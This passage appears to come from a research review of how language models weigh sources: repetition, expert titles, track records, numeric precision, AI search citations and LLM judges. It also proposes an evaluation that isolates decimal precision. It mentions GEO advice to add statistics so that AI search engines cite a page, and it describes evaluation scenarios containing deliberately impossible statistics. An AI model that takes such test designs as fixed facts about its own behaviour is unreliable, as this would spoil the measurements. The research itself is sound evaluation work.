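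Repetition could also have helped the analyst in Pradhan and Goley's chats, because an interval of 74.97 to 75.03% nearly repeats the 75% twice. But the analyst had less influence with that interval than with a wider one, so the interval's other effects must have outweighed any benefit from repetition.

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. They had more success when they further trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect by almost 80% and preserved most of the model's original preferences.

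These models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. When they could also answer "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking of sources. Direct questions about which of two sources was more credible were less dependable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables. An evaluation that relies only on such questions could therefore misrepresent which sources models follow.

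### Endorsements from experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models give more weight to people with higher qualifications. They took multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine and added a line saying that a particular kind of person thought the answer was, for example, B. The person gave no reasons, so only the job title could make the endorsement more or less persuasive. They used four levels of expertise in each field.

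The clearest results come from a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. It got 54.3% of them right without an endorsement. The table shows how endorsements changed its accuracy.

| Who endorsed the answer | Correct endorsement | Wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
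| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The model followed the physician far more than the students, whether the physician was right or wrong. It also became more confident when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. It became less accurate when a first-year student gave the correct answer, as if the student's support counted against that answer.

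Mammen and colleagues describe this pattern as representative of all 11 models, but their full results are less regular. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5 14B became more accurate after wrong endorsements, by 11 points with a professor's and 19 with a high school student's. Its baseline accuracy was only about 30%, so the extra line may have changed its guesses for reasons unrelated to expertise. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so even the reasoning models could not work through the problem first.

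Some of the deference to experts called "authority bias" is reasonable. A board-certified physician is more likely to be right about a medical question than a first-year student. If the physician is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 54% of the time should usually defer. The prompts don't include how often each person is right, so a fall in the model's accuracy after a wrong endorsement doesn't show that it trusted the physician too much. Deference is harder to defend in algebra, where a model can check the answer if it can reason before answering.

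The explicit job titles may also explain why these effects are much larger than those of seniority and conflicts of interest in Pradhan and Goley's chats, where both were only implied.

In another experiment, Mammen and colleagues collected correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high school student, without any mention of a professor or student. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the two styles. They report that subtracting this difference from the model's activations while it worked improved its performance when a labelled expert endorsed a wrong answer.

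This suggests that writing like an expert and having an expert's title affect a model in overlapping ways, which would fit Pradhan and Goley's finding that competent-sounding methods strongly influence models. However, altering a model's activations can change its behaviour in many ways at once, so the overlap is only a plausible explanation.

### A track record and the story behind it

Models can use evidence of a source's past accuracy when the prompt includes it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes a fictional village where Oren and Teo predict each week whether the river will rise or fall. The prompt includes a 20-week log in which one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. For new river forecasts, all six models gave more credence to the better forecaster's prediction, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale.

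The experiment then tested whether this trust would carry over to other subjects. One forecaster endorsed an explanation of a local event, for example that a summer fever came from the village's goat pens. In some versions, the better forecaster also attributed their success to either reading a marked post in the water or hearing from a river spirit. The log stayed the same, and nothing in the prompt showed whether the explanation was true.

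The table shows how many more points models gave to natural explanations, such as the goat pens, when the better forecaster endorsed them instead of the worse one.

| Model | No account of method | Marked post | River spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.5 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
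| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | −2.2 | −13.1 |

Crediting a spirit instead of a measuring post reduced the better forecaster's advantage in every model, by about 5 to 18 points. This may well be sensible, because someone who thinks a spirit controls their river forecasts could forecast well but still be a poor judge of what causes a fever.

Another test replaced the spirit with an "intuitive sense" of the river. Haiku and Qwen penalised intuition at least as much as the spirit, so they may penalise any method that nobody can check. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised the spirit more.

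The marked post didn't generally increase the better forecaster's advantage, even though it is a sensible way to measure a river. Only Qwen gave the better forecaster a clearly larger advantage with the post than with no account, and four models gave a smaller one. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, by contrast, a valid methodology description greatly increased the analyst's influence. One likely reason is that the analyst had no track record, so the description was the best evidence available. The villagers' log already showed who was accurate, and knowing how to read a post is weak evidence of knowing what causes disease. But the comparison rests on only eight events, so small differences between the columns may be noise.

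### Specific evidence without specific numbers

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested a cue they call "specificity and detail", which sounds close to numeric precision. They gave models science questions with detailed or general evidence for the correct answer, and asked them to answer and state their level of confidence.

The study's examples vary the amount of verbal detail, not numeric precision. For a question about what the philosopher's stone turns base materials into, the detailed evidence mentions 16th-century experiments with "precise measurements and procedures", while the general evidence refers to mentions in ancient texts. Neither gives a measurement. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model prefers 75.34% to 75%.

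Kim and colleagues' results give a reason to be wary of detail in general. Gemini 1.5 Flash reported higher average confidence with detailed evidence than with general evidence (97.6% compared with 94.4%), but it was less accurate (79.5% compared with 87.0%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the answer harder to extract. The scoring may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, because it compared the wording of each response with a reference answer and could have penalised a more specific term.

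The source affected Gemini's reported confidence more than the detail did. That confidence averaged 98.1% with evidence from a reputable source and 82.2% with evidence from an anonymous or informal one, while accuracy hardly changed. But the effects of source and detail both largely disappeared when the researchers instead measured confidence by the probability of the model's answer or by how often it repeated the same answer.

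These studies show that precision competes with many other cues, but not how strong it is in comparison. They measure correlations, shifts in probability, changes in accuracy, and ratings, which have no common scale. None varies a source's identity and its numeric precision together. An experimenter could do this by having a government agency and an anonymous user report conflicting figures, then switching which one gives the decimals.

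### Do statistics help a page get cited by AI search?

AI search engines look up web pages and write an answer with links to some of them. Publishers want those links, and an industry called generative engine optimization (GEO) sells advice on how to get them. A common tip is to add statistics.

The advice goes back to *GEO*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. They rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently each page appeared in an AI-generated answer. Adding statistics was one of the most effective edits, and the best edits increased a page's visibility by up to about 40%.

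*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) mentions a more recent benchmark in which most of these methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked. Adding statistics could be an exception, so publishers can't decide whether to do it from this result alone.

Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, all running small models. The answers contained 468,037 citations. They examined 14 features of the cited pages, including length, headings, lists, tables and how closely the text matched people's questions. None of these features was a count of statistics or numbers. The closest was whether a page had tables, which had no reliable effect.

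Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, analysed about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They tested more than 60 features on about 10,000 pages. The features they name don't include statistics either, so neither study can confirm or refute the original claim.

Their main findings do agree. Pages that used the same language as people's questions received more citations, while popular tricks such as adding a list of frequently asked questions did little. Moore and Dunne work for a company that runs a platform for tracking AI citations, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. For example, they say longer pages have a clear advantage, but their full table shows a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The agreement with Chen and Koudas makes the broad result more credible.

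Both studies also show why comparing pages with and without statistics could be misleading. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across different websites, those with a list of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations. Within the same website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Popular websites used these lists more often and received more citations for other reasons. Well-known websites may also publish more statistics, so statistics could appear to attract citations even if they had no effect.

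### Citation and belief

A model can cite a page only if the engine's own search returns it. Chen and Koudas sent their questions to ChatGPT's model again and recorded its searches. For each question, the model consulted 26 pages on average and cited about three. All 22,315 pages it cited came from those searches. Among pages of the same website, how often and how prominently a page appeared in the search results explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the page's own features explained 2.8%.

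Citations therefore depend heavily on a step that has little to do with trust. A statistic might help a page appear in a search because it contains the words somebody searched for, and it might also make the model more likely to choose that page from the results. Citation counts can't separate these effects. The order of the sources can also affect which ones a model cites. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference.

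A link also doesn't show that the model accepted the page's claim. An assistant asked about Aurex could cite the analyst's page for the 75% figure and the bank's for 48%, then advise the investor to assume 50%, without fully accepting either source's figure.

Models can also rely on beliefs that no cited page supports. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models descriptions of competing products and told them the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

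Researchers could test whether precise statistics make a model believe a page by showing it two versions of the page, one with "about 75%" and one with "75.34%", in the same position among the same other sources. They would have to check the number in the model's answer, because that would reveal more about its trust in the page than whether the answer links to it.

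## How should an evaluation separate warranted from unwarranted trust?

Suppose an evaluator shows a model 100 false figures and counts how many it rejects. A model that rejects every figure gets a perfect score. If the evaluator adds 100 true figures, that model's score falls to 50%, the same as a model that accepts every figure.

When Pradhan and Goley asked models to review single messages, the models criticised every valid one, so counting objections would have made every model look excellent at catching impossible statistics.

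A test made only of wrong claims can also rank models misleadingly. In part of *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the prompt for a multiple-choice question included a source's wrong answer and the percentage of times that source was right. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for the source's wrong one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
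|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded most to the difference between a good source and a bad one, and GPT-5.4 hardly responded to it, yet GPT-5.4 scores best in the last column and Gemma worst. The source was wrong in all of these trials, so deferring to it could only hurt. But Gemma got only 59% of the questions right without help, so it had good reason to follow a source that was right 90% of the time.

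The audit also included some correct endorsements. When a subject expert endorsed the right option, the models chose it in 84.9% of valid responses, compared with 49.9% when a neutral sentence replaced the endorsement. A model that ignored experts would have missed that gain. The audit didn't pair the stated percentages with correct options, so we can't tell whether Gemma's deference would have improved its accuracy overall.

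### The discernment gap

The discernment gap is SPI with valid statistics minus SPI with impossible ones. A model that ignores the analyst in both cases has a gap of 0, so a model can't score well by distrusting everything. A model that copies the analyst in both cases also has a gap of 0.

Models with the same gap can still behave very differently. Suppose a cautious model has an SPI of 0.25 with valid statistics and 0 with impossible ones, while a trusting model has 0.95 and 0.70. Both gaps are 0.25, but the cautious model gives a sound analyst no more weight than if all four sources counted equally, and the trusting model mostly follows an analyst whose figures can't be right. An evaluator should therefore report the SPI with valid statistics alongside the gap. The SPI without any statistics is also a useful baseline.

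### Three prompts that ask for more care

Pradhan and Goley tried to close the gap between what models could detect in isolation and what they did in the chats. They added one of three prompts to the assistant's instructions, using chats where the analyst had no allies:

- The generic prompt told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically.
- The statistical prompt told it to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent and to flag any source whose numbers didn't add up.
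- The checklist told it to check whether the reported precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation or effect exceeded known limits for that type of data, and whether the method suited the study. It also told the model to give less weight to sources that failed.

The next table gives the discernment gap for each prompt. The gaps come from subtracting rounded figures, so they could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

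| Model | No added prompt | Generic | Statistical | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The checklist widened the gap in all six models. Pradhan and Goley still conclude that their prompts produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", and the SPI levels behind the gaps show why.

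| Model | Valid statistics, no prompt | Valid statistics, checklist | Impossible statistics, no prompt | Impossible statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
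| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Pradhan and Goley looked for a prompt that would reduce trust in impossible statistics but not in valid ones. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did not meet this standard because they lost some trust in both. The discernment gap instead compares the sizes of the two losses. Opus's trust fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones, so it became both more sceptical and more discerning.

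In the Aurex chat, the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%. Without a prompt, Opus's average SPIs correspond to estimates of 65.7% when the analyst's statistics are valid and 65.4% when they are impossible. With the checklist, the corresponding estimates are 60.5% and 54.1%. An investor would then get a noticeably different answer when the analyst's statistics were impossible, but would also benefit less from a sound analyst.

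Sonnet responded to the statistical prompt with "blanket skepticism", as its SPI fell by about the same amount with impossible statistics as with valid ones. GPT-5.4 with the checklist was more selective, and its SPI fell by 0.22 with impossible statistics but only 0.04 with valid ones. Opus did nearly as well with the statistical prompt, with drops of 0.24 and 0.05.

Haiku, Qwen and OLMo trusted valid statistics more with the checklist. Qwen and OLMo also trusted impossible statistics more, and the gap between the two widened only because their trust in valid ones rose further. Someone worried about fabricated figures would be worse off giving Qwen the checklist, even though its gap rose from 0 to 0.12. Haiku technically met Pradhan and Goley's standard, but its trust in impossible statistics fell by just 0.01.

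A model that loses trust in valid statistics isn't necessarily wrong, either. The chats have no true answer, so Opus's original SPI of 0.68 may have been too high. A careful checker could also reasonably object to some of the valid messages. For example, the marketing analyst's interval and p-value are inconsistent under an ordinary t-test, so a model that objected would be following its instructions.

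Pradhan and Goley give no margins of error for these results and don't break them down by setting. The breakdown matters because only the venture capital interval is clearly impossible. The checklist may have made models reject that interval, or distrust a high correlation that could be genuine.

They also call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, because its writer has to know in advance which errors to look for. That is a fair objection to the item about correlation limits, which few people would think to include. But comparing an interval with its sample size is a routine check, and a company could reasonably ask for it without expecting any particular error.

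### What paired edits have found

Researchers who use language models to judge other models' answers have a similar problem. A judge might prefer an answer because it is better or because it is longer, more confident or more technical, and in ordinary answers these features often occur together. Researchers separate them by editing one feature without changing the answer's correctness, then checking whether the verdict changes.

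Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six models for 12 biases in this way. One edit added an invented book reference to an answer. They measured how often a judge kept its verdict after an edit, and how often it did so when shown the unedited answers again. The second measurement is essential because if a judge keeps 90% of its verdicts after an edit but only 92% when nothing has changed, the edit had little effect.

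*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to numeric precision. One feature they edited was "concreteness", which covers specific details such as numerical values and complex terms. Their illustration adds trailing zeros to a wrong answer, so that 0.11 becomes 0.110 and 0.9 becomes 0.90. In the experiment, a language model rewrote 362 pairs of answers to add concrete details to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. The table shows how often a judge that had originally picked the better answer switched to the worse one.

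| Judge | Switched to the worse answer |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.1% |

Prometheus and Auto-J, small models trained specifically to judge answers, were far more susceptible than the best general-purpose models. The edits add terminology as well as numbers, so we can't say how much of the effect came from the numbers.

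This score also shares a weakness with tests that use only false figures. The extra details are always in the worse answer, so a judge that marked answers down for containing numbers would never switch to that answer and would look perfectly robust.

To build a better judge, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples where bad answers had the misleading features. This cut its average switching rate across all the biases from 26.9% to 10.8%, but its accuracy was then higher on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). The judge may have learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar method, adding a suspect feature to answers that the model should reject. If decimals were the feature, such training could teach a model to distrust precise sources even when they were right.

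*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments with those of reward models, which score answers to help train other models. The researchers edited answers to add length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, while guessing would produce disagreement on about half.

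When just one of two answers in these reward models' training data contained jargon, people preferred that answer only 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have amplified this slight preference. They also favored vague answers that made many broad claims, so they weren't simply rewarding specific detail.

The majority judgment of human raters is a reasonable standard for style but a poor one for trust, since people also respond to numeric precision that has no evidence behind it. Evaluating trust requires knowing how accurate the sources are.

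It is hard for a language model to rewrite one feature of an answer without changing others. *RATE* (2024) found that rewrites also changed things like grammar and tone. It therefore rewrites the answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compares the two rewritten versions. Any quirks of the rewriting should then affect both.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) changed only the labels on two answers, without rewriting the answers themselves. On one set of comparisons, swapping the "2025" and "1950" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the answer labelled "2025". GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled "expert". Because each answer had each label in turn, differences in quality couldn't explain the shift.

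### A test that isolates numeric precision

Numeric precision is easier to edit than style, because a short program can replace the digits without changing anything else. Suppose a chat is about a subscription service with 30 million customers. An analyst estimates its retention rate from a random sample of 5,000, and three other sources give lower figures. The analyst's message and record vary in three ways.

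| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Headline figure | 75%, 75.3% or 75.34% |
| 95% interval | None, ±1.2 points or ±0.1 points |
| Track record shown in the prompt | 18 of the last 20 estimates close to the truth, or 10 of 20 |

Using every combination gives 18 versions. An evaluator can then measure the effect of the extra digits separately from the effects of the interval and the track record.

The sample size matters because 75.34% can't be a simple share of 2,400 accounts. With 5,000 customers, all three headline figures are possible and correspond to 3,750, 3,765 and 3,767 people.

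The usual formula gives an interval of about ±1.2 points for a sample of 5,000. An interval of ±0.1 points would require roughly 700,000 customers, so it is clearly impossible with this sample. The two intervals have the same number of characters, and neither adds a number near 75 that could act as another anchor.

Everything else in the message should stay fixed to remove the confounds in Pradhan and Goley's chats. The methodology description should be identical in every version, and none of the sources should use "about" or "around". Versions without an interval can use a neutral phrase of similar length instead.

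Extra digits also change the figure slightly: 75.34% is higher than 75%, so some chats should use 74.7% and 74.66% instead. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five, such as 75, as round numbers. Adding chats with 73%, 73.3% and 73.34% would help show whether a model is responding to decimals or avoiding round numbers.

The digits and the interval test for different failures. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judge's bias, which is a response to something irrelevant, from an error caused by a lack of knowledge or poor reasoning. A model that favours 75.34% when digits have nothing to do with reliability has a bias, while one that accepts ±0.1 may just have failed to do the arithmetic. Better instructions might fix one problem without affecting the other.

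### When following precision is correct

Favouring 75.34% over 75% can be warranted. Under the likelihood-ratio standard, precision is good evidence of reliability if informed sources use it more than guessers do. The test therefore needs a condition in which precise sources are more accurate.

The prompt could include past estimates by other analysts at the same firm, along with the true figures. In one condition, the analysts who gave decimals would usually be closer to the truth than the rest, and in the other they would be no closer. A model whose trust is warranted should favour decimals only in the first condition.

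The evaluator should also generate the true retention rates and give each source a known typical error. The evaluator could then calculate how much weight each source deserves, which Pradhan and Goley couldn't do. This design also avoids Learn2Discern's problem of supposedly reliable sites that are no more accurate than the rest.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of the firm's analysts are careful, with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and half are careless, with a typical error of 10. The average of the other three sources has a typical error of 5. The prompt doesn't include the individual analyst's own track record. If the errors are independent and don't lean in either direction, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

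best weight for the analyst = (others' error)² / ((others' error)² + (analyst's error)²)

A careful analyst should get a weight of 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50, and a careless one 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20. In the informative condition, only careful analysts give decimals, so the format identifies the kind of analyst. In the uninformative condition, both kinds give decimals equally often. The average squared error is then 62.5 for either format, and the best fixed weight is 25 / (25 + 62.5), or about 0.29.

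The table compares these weights with the SPI of four imaginary models.

| | Informative, 75% | Informative, 75.34% | Uninformative, 75% | Uninformative, 75.34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Model that always favours decimals | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model that ignores decimals | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Model that distrusts the analyst | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
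| Model that learns from past estimates | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The model that always favours decimals would look perfect to an evaluator who ran only the informative condition. Running only the uninformative condition would lead the evaluator to call that model biased and perhaps to praise the model that distrusts the analyst.

An evaluation that runs both conditions can subtract the effect of decimals in the uninformative condition from their effect in the informative one. The ideal result is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. The model that learns from past estimates gets 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17, and the other three get 0.

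The levels also matter here because the three models shouldn't be treated as equally good. If the other sources average 60% and a careful analyst says 75.34%, the best estimate is about 67.7%. The model that ignores decimals gives 64.4%, a fairly small loss. The one that discounts the analyst's figure gives 60.8% and discards most of the evidence.

### Asking about credibility, and adding new evidence

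To distinguish trust from anchoring, the evaluator should also ask about credibility in a separate run. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 for every source would detect smaller changes in trust than asking which sources are most and least reliable, as Pradhan and Goley did. If extra digits changed the estimate but not the rating, anchoring would be a likely explanation.

A model can hold one of two identical estimates more firmly than the other. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% after seeing either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is a head, the estimate should rise to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second.

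Li and colleagues gave nine open models evidence about a coin, then added new tosses to see how far their predictions moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the original evidence counted for in the model's predictions. For 64 original tosses, this number should be 64. When the prompt listed every toss, it was between 20 and 53, depending on the model. When the prompt gave only the total numbers of heads and tails, it ranged from 9 to 151. When the model first wrote out the totals in its reasoning, it was between 58 and 67 for either format.

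A test of precision could borrow this method. After the model gives its estimate, a fifth source could join the chat and report 55%. If the decimals really make the model trust the analyst more, its estimate should move less towards 55% than it does when the analyst says 75%.

The coin results also affect how the evaluator should present track records. A list of 20 past estimates and the sentence "18 of the last 20 were close" contain similar information, but models may give them different weight. The evaluator should use one format throughout or test both. A list should mark each estimate as close or not without showing the number, because its digits would be another cue. Comparing the same claim from a stronger and a weaker source, as in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, would show whether models respond to the record at all.

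The test would need dozens of scenarios with different subjects and figures. Invented companies and sources, like those Schuster and colleagues used, would prevent models from relying on what they already know. The evaluator should also vary the order of the sources and which one gives decimals, and run some chats twice unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.
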